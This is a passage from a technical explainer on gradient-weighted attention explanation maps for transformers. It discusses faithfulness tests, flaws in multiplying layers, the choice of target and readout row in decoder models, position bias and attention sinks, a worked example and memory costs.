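Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether the sign of a token's explanation score matches the direction of its influence on the model's answer. For each example, they removed the token with the largest absolute score and measured how the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They counted a violation if confidence rose after removing a token with a positive score, or fell after removing one with a negative score.

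Removing a token can produce an input unlike anything the model saw in training. To reduce this problem, Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of doing it: deleting the token, setting all attention to it to zero, and replacing it with a mask token (or a vector of zeros for an image region). They tried nine explanation methods on eight kinds of model and nine datasets. The transformers among the models were VisualBERT and LXMERT, both answering questions about images. The average violation rates for these two were:

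| Method | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| GAE | 21.2% |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method, with LRP | 26.5% |
| Attention × gradient in the last layer only | 28.7% |
| Integrated gradients (gradients averaged on the way from a blank input to the real one) | 41.9% |
| Attention × length of the value vector | 42.3% |
| Rollout | 43.4% |
| Raw attention | 45.4% |
| LRP scores of the last layer only | 46.1% |
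| Random scores | 46.8% |
| Input × gradient | 50.1% |

The three methods that perform notably better than the rest all multiply by the attention gradient. Raw attention is barely better than chance, and correcting for the length of the value vectors helps very little, because a length has no sign. GAE performs best, but in about one in five of its maps, the token it ranks highest made the answer less likely.

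Liu and colleagues also tested the gradient's sign and size separately. On Yelp restaurant and business reviews, raw attention had a violation rate of 31%. Multiplying it by only the sign of the gradient lowered the rate to 16%, by only the size to 15%, and by the full gradient to 2%, so both parts matter. They conclude that a good method must distinguish support from suppression, and they criticise raw attention for giving every token a positive score.

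GAE's scores are never negative either, but GAE uses the signs before discarding them, which explains its first place. Clipping removes opposing links inside the network, so the top-scoring token usually supports the answer. The test doesn't detect what clipping loses, however. A GAE map passes if its top token supports the answer, even when a far more influential token opposed the answer and received no relevance. A method with signed scores could rank that second token first, correctly mark it as negative, and also pass with a quite different map.

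A map may also be better than a violation suggests. Liu and colleagues noticed that lower-ranked tokens often had the right direction even where the top one did not, and they think this is why older tests, which remove many tokens at once, don't detect the problem. But there are reasons to expect worse results in large decoders. Attention times gradient had a violation rate of 6.9% in the simpler attention models and 28.7% in the transformers. When Liu and colleagues added layers to the simpler models on two review datasets, violations became more common for almost every method. Both transformers in the study are small encoders by today's standards.

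### Counting later layers twice

The gradient at an attention map already includes the effect of all later layers, so multiplying the layers' matrices together propagates relevance through those layers a second time.

A small example shows the effect. Suppose that "umbrella" reaches the last position only by way of the position of "home". To keep the arithmetic simple, let every vector be a single number, give each layer one head, and let "umbrella" have the value 1. In layer 1, "home" draws on "umbrella" with weight 0.5. In layer 2, the last position draws on "home" with weight 0.4. Nothing else affects y, including the word "home" itself, so

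y = 0.4 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.2

All of this came from "umbrella", and a correct division of credit would give it 0.2 and give "home" nothing.

The gradient for the link in layer 1 is 0.4, the share that layer 2 passes on, so attention times gradient is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In layer 2, the position of "home" holds the value 0.5 that it received from "umbrella", so the gradient is 0.5 and the product is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Each link's score equals the whole of y, which is reasonable for a link because cutting either one would bring y to zero. But the relevance matrix gives "umbrella" the product of the two scores, 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, while "home" gets 0.2 for the second link alone. "Home" therefore scores five times as high as "umbrella", even though it only passed along the information from "umbrella".

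Rescaling y can reverse this ranking, because a larger target multiplies the scores of longer routes by more. With 10y as the target, each link scores 2, so "umbrella" gets 2 × 2 = 4 and "home" gets 2.

*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) makes this objection in terms of units. A plain attention weight is a proportion, and multiplying proportions along a route gives another proportion. Multiplying a weight by its gradient makes it a contribution to the output, in the output's unit. If y were a length in metres, Ā₁ would be in metres and Ā₂Ā₁ in square metres. GAE adds these to each other and to an identity matrix, which has no unit. A score in R is therefore not an amount of y, and the scores in a row do not add up to y.

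How much this matters depends on how the scores are used. As long as the entries of Ā are far below 1, which *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* also reports, the main consequence is that GAE undervalues indirect influence. The ranking may still be good enough to find the important words in many prompts. Input times gradient would assign the credit perfectly in the example above, 0.2 to "umbrella" and 0 to "home", but it had the worst violation rate of all the methods that Liu and colleagues tried on transformers. Real networks are not linear, so a method with a sound derivation for the linear case may not give better maps. Even so, the argument above shows that a GAE score can't be read as the number of logits that a token contributed.

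### Shifting every value vector by a constant

A further problem concerns the gradients themselves. Add the same vector c to every value vector in a head. Since each row of A sums to 1, the head's output at every position changes by exactly c:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ(vⱼ + c) = oᵢ + c

The layer's output matrix turns this c into another constant vector, and subtracting that vector from the layer's output bias cancels it. The new model then produces the same output as the old one for every input. *BEFT* (2025), a paper on fine-tuning only the bias terms of language models, uses this identity to show that a bias on the values and a bias on the output are equivalent.

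The attention gradients are not the same, however. The gradient gᵢ stays as it was, because everything after the layer is unchanged, but

∂y/∂Aᵢⱼ = gᵢ · (vⱼ + c) = gᵢ · vⱼ + gᵢ · c

Every gradient in row i moves up or down by the same amount, gᵢ · c. GAE then clips at zero, and a different set of links may survive. Suppose the last position attends to three tokens:

| Token | Attention | Gradient | GAE product | Product after a shift of +0.5 | Product after a shift of −0.5 |
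|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start marker | 0.7 | −0.05 | 0 | 0.315 | 0 |
| "umbrella" | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0 |
| "walked" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0 |

The three models compute the same function, but their rows differ. In the original model, "umbrella" ranks first and the start marker's value is zero. The positive shift puts the start marker first by a wide margin, and the negative shift leaves the whole row at zero. As the positive shift grows, the row approaches a multiple of raw attention, which the gradient was supposed to correct.

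This happens because each gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight while holding the others fixed. Under softmax, when one weight rises, others must fall, so the model's behaviour depends only on the differences between the gradients in a row. Their common level depends on an arbitrary choice of parameterization, yet it affects which values GAE treats as positive.

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) tested explanations with a similar construction. It added a constant to every input of an image classifier, adjusted the first layer's bias to cancel the constant, and compared the attributions for the original and adjusted networks. If the attributions differ, at least part of the explanation must come from something other than the function that both networks compute.

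Such shifts occur in ordinary work. The *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module of TransformerLens, a software library for studying the internals of language models, moves all value biases into the output bias by default. The reason given in its documentation is that a value bias has a constant effect, because attention weights add up to 1. For a model with value biases, GAE could then produce different maps from the original and processed weights. Anyone checking this should switch off another default, the centring of the final output weights, which leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes individual logits and therefore the target. Models without value biases are unaffected by this conversion, but their value vectors may still share a large component, which would shift the gradients in the same way.

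One remedy is to differentiate with respect to the scores that go into the softmax. *FlashAttention* gives the formula for this gradient, which in the notation used here is

Aᵢⱼ(∇Aᵢⱼ − Σₖ Aᵢₖ∇Aᵢₖ)

The sum is the average gradient in the row, weighted by attention. A constant shift raises ∇Aᵢⱼ and the average equally, so it cancels. In the example the average is 0.075, and the three tokens score −0.0875, 0.065 and 0.0225 in all three versions of the model. These scores measure something slightly different, which is whether y would rise if the position attended more to a given token and less to the others. They always add up to zero across a row, so even if every token a position attends to supports the answer, the weaker supporters get negative scores and clipping would remove them. The first position in a decoder can attend only to itself, so it would always score zero.

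## Adapting the method to decoder-only models

GAE's self-attention rule, R ← R + ĀR, works in a decoder exactly as it does in an encoder, with no extra rule for the causal mask. A has only zeros above its diagonal, so Ā does too, and multiplying such matrices preserves those zeros. A token therefore cannot gain relevance to an earlier position. This depends on the attention weights, because the gradient gᵢ · vⱼ is usually non-zero even when the mask hides token j from position i. A method that uses only gradients has to apply the mask again.

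Adapting the method to decoder-only models changes which row of the relevance matrix we read and which output value we explain. The causal mask also introduces a bias towards early tokens that encoders do not have.

### Which row to read

Chefer and colleagues read an encoder's map from the row of the classification token, which attends to the whole input and often comes first. In a decoder, the first position attends only to itself, so its row would contain one score and zeros elsewhere. A decoder computes the next token's logits from the final vector at the last position, so to explain "soaked", we need the row of "was", the last word of the prompt. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2026), in *DEX-AR*, call this final vector the "sole information bottleneck" for the next token, since everything that earlier words or an image contribute must pass through it.

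*FastRM* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that row j of R explains token j + 1. It is easy to be off by one. Suppose we run the whole text, including "soaked", through the model at once. The position of "soaked" comes after the prediction and cannot affect it, so its gradients are zero in every layer. Its row therefore stays as it began, with 1 for "soaked" and 0 for everything else, which makes the mistake of reading it easy to notice. Reading the row of "she" is a harder mistake to notice, because "was" may have used information from "she" in several layers, and the row then looks like a normal explanation. Shen writes that row t scores relevance to the generation of token t, which is right only if t numbers the position that makes the prediction.

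The readout position can hold something other than a word. In *Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers*, the model predicts each dose at the token for the patient's current state, so the relevance map for the fifth dose is the fifth state's row in the relevance matrix.

In the last layer, the readout row is the only row of Ā that can be non-zero. After the last attention step, nothing moves information between positions, so the logit of "soaked" depends only on the vector at "was". If "umbrella" attended differently in the last layer, its own vector would change, but the vector at "was" would not. One layer earlier, the row of "umbrella" matters because "was" can still draw on that position in the last layer, and a change there alters both the key and the value that "was" uses. This gives a quick check on an implementation, since several non-zero rows in the last layer mean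 that the target includes predictions at more than one position, as a loss summed over the whole text would.

Bousselham and colleagues produce the same pattern in every layer by changing the target. After each layer, they apply the model's output matrix to the last position's vector to get an early estimate of the logit. They differentiate that estimate with respect to the same layer's attention, so only the last row can have a gradient. They build their maps from that row's gradient without a relevance matrix, which avoids the problem with multiplying layers but misses indirect routes. If attention moved content from "umbrella" to "home" in an early layer and from "home" to "was" in a later one, the maps would assign the relevance to "home" rather than "umbrella".

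### Which number to explain

The usual target is the logit of the generated token, but one could also differentiate its probability or log-probability. All three measure how strongly the model favours the token, but they can give quite different rankings of the prompt's tokens. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, found this by applying integrated gradients to a small open language model on 120 short questions. The correlation between rankings was 0.57 for the logit and log-probability, 0.62 for the logit and probability, and 0.47 for the log-probability and probability.

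The chain rule shows where the differences come from. The log-probability is the token's logit minus the logarithm of a sum over all logits, so its gradient also involves the competing tokens. Let D be the gradient of the chosen logit minus the average gradient of the competing logits, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

| Target | Gradient | Factor on D at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | chosen logit only | (does not use D) |
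| Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) | D | 1 |
| Log-probability | (1 − p)D | 0.01 |
| Probability | p(1 − p)D | 0.0099 |

When a decoder assigns its token a probability p close to 1, the gradients of p and log p nearly vanish. This happens often, for instance when the model finishes a word or a set phrase. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) derives the factor 1 − p in the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p, and shows that the log-odds avoid this factor. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026), an LRP-style method, explains logits partly for the same reason.

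In some methods, a common factor would only scale down the whole map. In GAE, as with doubling y, it affects longer routes more, so a factor of 0.01 makes routes with two attention steps 10,000 times weaker. Indirect influence would therefore drop out of the map for the model's most confident predictions. Differentiating the cross-entropy loss, as Sengupta and colleagues do, introduces this factor.

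Nguyen's lowest correlation, between probability and log-probability, probably does not apply to GAE. For a given input, the two gradients differ only by the constant factor p, so the rankings should be nearly identical when the entries in Ā are small. In integrated gradients, by contrast, p changes along the path from the blank input to the real one. The logit's gradient differs from those of the other targets by more than a constant factor, because the logit ignores the competing tokens.

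That omission is the logit's main weakness. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the logits' gradients but not the probabilities. Suppose a link raises the logit of "soaked" by 0.2 and every other logit by 0.3. With the logit as target, GAE counts the link as support for "soaked", even though it makes "soaked" less likely.

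*Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) describes a related problem in GPT-2, whose raw logits lie around −100. LRP divides up the value of the target, so it ended up explaining this arbitrary offset. The paper's remedy is to subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, or to explain the difference between two logits when there is a natural alternative such as "dry". GAE uses only gradients, so a constant offset does not affect it, but a shift that varies with the input does. The log-odds also cancel any shift shared by all the logits, and they do not vanish at high confidence, so they look like a better default for GAE than the plain logit.

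### One map per generated token

Each token of an answer has its own target, gradients and readout row, so a 50-token answer has 50 relevance maps. *H-POPE* (2024) tests whether vision-language models report objects that are not in the picture. It used a tool that returns one map per token, and averaged only the maps for "Yes", "No" and the object or attribute in question.

The choice of token matters because a model draws on different parts of its input as it generates a sentence. Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026), in *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, asked four models to name the fruit in a photograph and then solve an unrelated maths puzzle, all in one response. Attention to the image peaked at the name of the fruit, and attention to the puzzle peaked at the number. The study measured attention weights, not relevance scores, but blocking attention to the image at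 its peak severely impaired the output.

The readout row also scores the words that the model has already written. In Nguyen's example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Most of the attribution for "noir" falls on "Le chien est", which is correct as an account of predicting the next word, but someone who wants to know which English word "noir" came from needs the answer "black". Over Nguyen's 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question received 25%. Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for concluding from such a map that the prompt did not matter.

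Nguyen also recomputed the attributions with the earlier answer words held fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a correlation of 0.63 with the old one. Hiding the answer words in a GAE heatmap does not have the same effect, because it leaves the prompt tokens' scores unchanged. No choice of columns can trace credit back through the selection of a token, which is a discrete step with no gradient. The model wrote "chien" because of "dog", but whatever the word "chien" itself contributes to "noir" is credited to "chien", and none of it to "dog".

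### How the causal mask favours early tokens

Take four tokens and two layers, and let every position spread its attention evenly over the tokens it can see. To isolate the effect of the mask, set Ā = A, as if every gradient were 1. Then R = I + 2A + A², and the last row is the sum of three parts:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One attention step (2A) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
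| Two attention steps (A²) | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Last row of R | 1.02 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 1.56 |

Token 1 scores more than 1.5 times as high as token 3, even though each position weighted all the tokens it could attend to equally. Routes with one attention step contribute equally to all four tokens, so the difference comes from routes with two. Token 1 can reach position 4 through positions 1, 2, 3 or 4, while token 3 can reach it only through positions 3 and 4. Token 4 scores highest because of the identity term.

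The tilt toward early tokens grows with depth. Wu, Wang and colleagues proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) that in an attention-only causal transformer with bounded weights, the first token's share of the cumulative attention approaches 1 as layers are added, regardless of the input text. Limiting each position to a fixed number of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it. If the first K tokens can all attend to one another, their combined share approaches 1 instead.

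Real models do not collapse in this way. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain this by including residual connections in the analysis, which keep information at its own position and so favour recent tokens. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens add to this bias. In ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters, they also measured how strongly the probability of the predicted token responded to each input token's embedding. Averaged over many texts, the response often formed a U, high at the beginning and end of the input and low in the middle.

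They then compared these profiles with three kinds of rollout, using a distance that measures how far, as a fraction of the text's length, the influence would have to move to turn one profile into the other. Over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the average distance was 0.62 for rollout without residual connections and 0.60 for rollout with the usual half-and-half split. It fell to 0.09 when the split was measured separately for each layer. The half-and-half split therefore does almost nothing to correct the tilt in deep models.

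The left arm of the U suggests that the tilt toward early tokens is not simply an error. Early tokens often do have more influence on the output, partly because more routes lead from them, and a faithful map should show that. A map that removes this advantage instead shows which tokens mattered more than their position alone would predict.

### Correcting for the receptive field

*Empowering Clinicians with Medical Decision Transformers* does remove it. Masking future tokens puts more attention on the initial ones, so the paper normalises the scores "based on the receptive field of attention", but it gives no formula. One reading is that each token's score is divided by the number of positions that can attend to it. In the example those numbers are 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the row becomes (0.26, 0.26, 0.32, 1.56). The first two tokens now have equal scores, and the third token's is slightly higher.

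Another reading follows Abnar and Zuidema's advice to correct for how many tokens each position can attend to. Multiplying row i of each attention map by i makes every visible weight 1, but the first three tokens then score 6, 5 and 4, so the scores still favor earlier tokens. Anyone reproducing the maps in the sepsis paper would have to guess which of these options it used.

Dividing by the number of positions works acceptably in the example because it has only two layers and every gradient is 1. In other cases, the correction can be far too weak or far too strong. In the twelve-layer rollout over three tokens described earlier, token 1 had 0.94 of the total and token 2 had 0.05. Dividing these scores by 3 and 2 respectively still leaves token 1 with 13 times the score of token 2.

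GAE usually errs in the other direction, because the entries of Ā are small. Take 24 layers with uniform attention again, but let each row of Ā sum to 0.01:

| | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 | token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last row of R | 0.076 | 0.068 | 0.064 | 1.06 |
| Divided by 4, 3, 2, 1 | 0.019 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 1.06 |

The division turns token 1's 18% lead over token 3 into a 69% lead for token 3. It overcorrects because most of the relevance came from routes with a single attention step, which had no bias toward earlier tokens. The overcorrection gets worse with longer prompts. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the first score is divided by 1,000 and the last by 1.

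A correction would have to depend on the model's own matrices. One could spread the total of each row of Ā evenly over the tokens that the position can attend to. One could then run the same update with these flattened matrices and divide the real scores by the result. Uniform attention would then give every token a score of 1 at any depth or scale. Gupta and colleagues use a simpler baseline for raw attention. They subtract the average attention that a part of the input receives over all generated tokens and samples, leaving only departures from that average.

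### Attention sinks

The first token also attracts attention through attention sinks, where individual heads put large weights on a token that carries little content, usually the first. A sink is visible in a single head's attention map, before any layers are multiplied, whereas the mask's bias toward early tokens appears even when every head spreads its attention evenly.

Sinks depend little on the token's content. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) notes that they persist in sequences of random tokens. In Llama-2, attention to the first token starts low and rises sharply around the second layer, as does the length of that token's vector. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), the sink forms within two layers even when the text has no start marker. The same paper reports that preventing a token in the middle of the text from attending to earlier tokens was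 enough to turn it into a sink. The mask puts the first token in the same situation, so it helps create sinks as well as the tilt.

Correcting the tilt would still not deal with sinks, which can also occur far from the start. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) found sinks at tokens 1,120 and 2,768 of a sequence in DeepSeek-14B. They behaved like ordinary tokens until layer 22 and like the first token from then on.

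Gradient weighting should help here, because sinks tend to have short value vectors. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) provides direct evidence from an encoder. In BERT's layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention goes to the separator token. From layer 5 on, where this attention becomes high, the gradients of the loss with respect to it become very small, so attending to the separator slightly more or less hardly changes the output.

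If a head gives the first token an attention weight of 0.8 with a gradient of 0.01, the product is 0.008, the same as for "umbrella" with a weight of 0.02 and a gradient of 0.4. Many heads use the first token as an attention sink, so the small positive products that remain after clipping can add up.

Nguyen's measurements also suggest caution. Integrated gradients, which are also a gradient method, gave 36% of the attribution to the tokens of the chat template, such as the markers that separate turns, and much of that went to the start-of-text marker. The comparison with GAE is loose, because integrated gradients start from a blank input that also lacks the start marker. Removing a sink entirely may disrupt a model even if a slight change in the sink's weight barely affects it. Some of the attribution may also be warranted, since *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that the sink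 carries global information that shapes the output.

Gradient weighting therefore probably weakens sinks without reliably removing them. It does not specifically affect the mask's tilt, which is mild in GAE only because small entries in Ā keep the longer routes weak. Any step that scales the rows of Ā up to 1, as Huang and colleagues do, would strengthen those routes and increase the tilt. For a heatmap, the simplest precaution is to exclude the start marker and template tokens from the colour scale and report their share of the relevance separately.

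### Image patches and words in one sequence

In a LLaVA-type vision-language model, a vision encoder turns the image into one vector per patch, a projection converts these vectors into the format of word embeddings, and a decoder receives them in one sequence with the text. Shen writes the sequence as image tokens, then prompt tokens, then generated tokens. The map consists of the patch entries from the readout row, arranged in the shape of the image. For LLaVA, this is a 24 by 24 grid of 576 patches.

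In most current models the patches come before the question, as *Encoded but Unused* (2026) points out, so the mask prevents them from attending to it. The vectors at the patch positions are the same whether the user asks about the colour of a bus or the number of passengers. In R, the patch rows are zero in every word column. A map can still differ between the two questions, because the text positions draw on different patches and the gradients change, but any selection of patches based on the question has to happen at the text positions.

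This order also makes normalising by the receptive field riskier. If 50 text tokens follow the 576 patches, 626 positions can attend to the first patch and only 51 to the last. The patches run row by row from the top left, so dividing by these counts would favour the bottom right corner over the top left by a factor of about 12.

A more basic limit is that the map stops at the decoder's input. GAE initializes relevance with the identity matrix, which assumes that each input vector is self-contained. This holds for word embeddings, but the patch vectors have already exchanged information in every layer of the vision encoder, which has no causal mask. A high score for a patch therefore means that the decoder used the vector at that grid position, though the vector's content may have come from elsewhere in the image.

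*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) describes relevance maps that also go back through the vision encoder. Its case study of LLaVA, however, computes relevance only for the inputs to the language model, on the grounds that the encoder was frozen during fine-tuning. A frozen encoder still mixes information across image patches.

This matters more for some patches than for others. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo, Fan and colleagues (2025) examined the encoder's attention maps and found that an ordinary patch relates mainly to its neighbours, so for most patches the location is roughly right. The exceptions are typically 3 to 5 patches per image. Their vectors are unusually long, they gather content from the whole foreground or background, and the decoder gives them about seven times as much attention as it gives the others. When Luo and colleagues had the language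 model translate such patches into words, those from pictures of cats yielded "cat" and related terms far more often than ordinary patches did.

These patches stand out in different dimensions of the vector than the sinks that arise inside the language model. Models given only these few patches as visual input did well on questions about simple scenes as a whole, but leaving the patches out improved answers about local details. On a relevance map, such a patch could appear as a bright dot on an empty stretch of wall. The dot may be faithful in that the model did rely on that vector, but a reader who looks at the wall will find no reason for the answer.

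Starting R at the image encoder's first layer extends the map back to the encoder's input. The gradient of the logit also reaches the encoder's attention maps, and a projection that handles each patch separately keeps R's columns in order. Some models instead use a resampler, which condenses the patches into a smaller set of tokens. *Paying More Attention to Image* (2024) reports that, of the models it studied, only LLaVA and Shikra allow attention to be laid over the picture, because they keep all the patches. It describes tracing a resampled token back to its patches as challenging. If the resampler uses cross-attention, GAE's rule for two sequences could in principle trace its tokens back to the patches.

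## Computing a map: algorithm, worked example and cost

Once we have chosen a token to explain, and with it a target y and a readout position t, GAE takes about a dozen lines:

```
run the model on the text up to position t, keeping A for every layer and head
y ← logit of the explained token at position t
run backward from y, keeping ∇A for every layer and head
R ← identity matrix
for each layer, from first to last:
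    Ā ← mean over heads of max(A × ∇A, 0)     (entry by entry)
    R ← R + ĀR                                (matrix product)
scores ← row t of R
delete score t                                (the token's relevance to itself)
scores ← scores / sum of scores
draw the scores over the words or image patches
```

During text generation, the model caches the keys and values of earlier tokens and computes attention only for the newest position, which yields one row of A per step. GAE needs all the rows, so the finished text has to go through the model again without the cache. One such pass gives the attention maps for every token of the answer, because the causal mask stops later tokens from changing earlier rows. Each token still needs its own gradients, so Shen counts one forward pass for the whole response and one backward pass per generated token.

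Towhee (2022), a software library from Zilliz, contains working code for the loop, adapted from the original implementation. The code produces explanations for CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, so the code is a useful template for decoders. It takes the row for the end-of-text position, drops the scores for the start marker and the end-of-text position itself, and divides the remaining scores by their sum.

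By default, this code skips every layer before number 11, counting from zero, so in a 12-layer model only the last layer contributes and R is I + Ā₁₂. It also requests the gradients one layer at a time, and each request starts again from the output, so 32 layers require going back through 528 layers in total instead of 32. Requesting all the gradients at once avoids this repetition.

For images, the drawing step also enlarges the grid of patch scores to the size of the picture, as Ben Melech Stan and colleagues do in LVLM-Interpret. LLaVA's grid is only 24 by 24 cells, so smooth edges in the heatmap come from the enlargement and don't show where within a patch the evidence lies.

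### A worked example

This example explains the token that a decoder predicts at position 3 of a three-token input. The decoder has two layers with two heads each. The attention weights and gradients below are invented. An entry such as 3 ← 1 means that position 3 draws on position 1.

The causal mask leaves layer 1 with six links:

| Link | Head 1: A × ∇A | Head 2: A × ∇A | Clipped products | Ā₁ |
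|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ← 1 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 2 ← 1 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 × (−1) = −0.3 | 0.3 and 0 | 0.15 |
| 2 ← 2 | 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0 and 0.7 | 0.35 |
| 3 ← 1 | 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.2 and 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 ← 2 | 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.2 | 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 3 ← 3 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.06 and 0.4 | 0.23 |

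R starts as the identity, so the first update simply adds Ā₁ to it:

| R after layer 1 | token 1 | token 2 | token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| position 1 | 1.10 | 0 | 0 |
| position 2 | 0.15 | 1.35 | 0 |
| position 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.23 |

In layer 2, the last layer, only the row of position 3 can have a gradient:

| Link | Head 1: A × ∇A | Head 2: A × ∇A | Clipped products | Ā₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
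| 3 ← 1 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.1 × (−1) = −0.1 | 0.1 and 0 | 0.05 |
| 3 ← 2 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 3 ← 3 | 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0 and 0.3 | 0.15 |

The second update leaves the first two rows of R alone. To the third it adds 0.05 times row 1, 0.30 times row 2 and 0.15 times row 3:

- token 1: 0.10 + 0.05 × 1.10 + 0.30 × 0.15 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.215
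- token 2: 0.10 + 0.30 × 1.35 + 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.520
- token 3: 1.23 + 0.15 × 1.23 = 1.4145

The readout row is therefore (0.215, 0.520, 1.4145). After we delete token 3's relevance to itself, the remaining scores add up to 0.735, of which token 1 has 29% and token 2 has 71%.

The link 3 ← 2 in layer 2 contributes most of token 2's score (0.405 of 0.520). Token 1 has no dominant route. It gets 0.10 from layer 1 alone, 0.05 from layer 2 alone and 0.065 from routes with an attention step in both.

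Without clipping, the averages in layer 1 would be 0.10 for 1 ← 1, then 0 and 0.25 for position 2, and 0.05, 0 and 0.23 for position 3. In layer 2 they would be 0, 0.30 and 0.10. The readout row then becomes:

- token 1: 0.05 + 0 × 1.10 + 0.30 × 0 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.055
- token 2: 0 + 0.30 × 1.25 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.375
- token 3: 1.23 + 0.10 × 1.23 = 1.353

The shares are now 13% and 87%. Token 1 loses more than half of its share because the two heads' values have opposite signs in every link between it and a later position, and clipping had removed the negative value each time.

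These numbers can also serve as a test for new code, since several common mistakes give recognisable results:

| Computation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.215 | 0.520 | 29% and 71% |
| No clipping, or clipping after the average over heads | 0.055 | 0.375 | 13% and 87% |
| Updating R from the last layer to the first | 0.1615 | 0.469 | 26% and 74% |
| GAE with 2y as the target | 0.560 | 1.280 | 30% and 70% |
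| Rollout | 0.990 | 1.0725 | 48% and 52% |

Clipping after averaging has no effect here because none of the averages is negative. All five versions rank token 2 first, so a reader glancing at the heatmap could not tell which version the code had computed.

A poor choice of colour scale can mislead as much as a wrong formula. With token 3's own score left in, token 2 appears at 37% of full strength and token 1 at 15%. If we remove that score but stretch the colours from the lowest remaining value to the highest, as many plotting functions do by default, token 1 appears blank even though it has 29% of the remaining total. Dividing the remaining scores by their sum and starting the colour scale at zero avoids both problems.

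### Computing only the readout row

The map uses one row of R, so there is no need to compute the others. Start with a row vector r that has a 1 at position t and zeros elsewhere, and go through the layers from last to first:

r ← r + rĀ

In the example, r starts as (0, 0, 1). Layer 2 turns it into (0.05, 0.30, 1.15), and layer 1 turns that into (0.215, 0.520, 1.4145), the same row as before. Because r multiplies Ā from the left, the factors stay in the same order in the product, so this avoids the reversed-order mistake in the table.

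For 640 tokens, the full update takes about 262 million multiplications per layer, and the row version takes about 410,000. Neither is much work for a modern graphics processor. The row version's greater advantage is that it runs from the last layer to the first, as the backward pass does, so a program can use each layer's gradients as soon as they are computed and then discard them.

### Memory

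Storing the attention matrix A is the main difficulty. *FlashAttention* and its successors are fast because they avoid storing it. They process the sequence in small blocks in fast on-chip memory. As *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) explains, they keep a running maximum of the scores and a running sum of their exponentials, which is enough to compute the correct output without holding the whole matrix. With these methods, GAE has no attention map to read and no stored tensor on which to request a gradient.

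The usual solution is to switch to a slower attention implementation, called "eager" in the widely used Transformers library. Under the library's faster settings, a request for attention maps may return nothing. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a page of the library's documentation, warns that basic attention scales poorly because it holds the full matrix in memory. It also describes how to change the setting while a model is loaded, so one can generate an answer at full speed and switch only for the explanation. A vision-language model can use different settings for its parts, so the image encoder can keep its fast attention if the map stops at the decoder's input.

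The memory for A is easy to estimate. LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. With 576 image patches and 64 text tokens, the sequence has 640 tokens, and the number of entries is

32 × 32 × 640² ≈ 419 million

At two bytes each, the entries of the attention matrices take 0.84 GB, and their gradients take the same amount again if the program keeps them all. Nearly half of the entries are zeros above the diagonal, but ordinary implementations store those too. The total of 1.7 GB is small compared with the roughly 14 GB that the model's weights occupy, but it grows with the square of the sequence length. A sequence of 6,400 tokens would need 168 GB, more than two 80 GB processors can hold, and 100,000 tokens would need about 41 terabytes.

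The backward pass also needs other intermediate results from each layer. By default, it may also compute gradients for the weights, which GAE never uses and which would take another 14 GB. Switching these off saves that memory, but the input embeddings still need gradients enabled, or the software may record nothing to differentiate.

GAE can be computed without quadratic memory, although the usual code needs it. The gradient for a link is gᵢ · vⱼ, so a program can compute any block of Ā from the queries, keys, values and output gradients of the positions involved, plus one softmax total per row. It can multiply, clip and average the block, add its contribution to r, and then discard the block. Memory would then grow linearly with sequence length. The arithmetic would still grow quadratically, as *LazyFlash* (2026) notes of fast attention in general. This approach would also require a custom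 GPU routine, which gives up much of the simplicity that made GAE attractive.

### Time, and a network that predicts the maps

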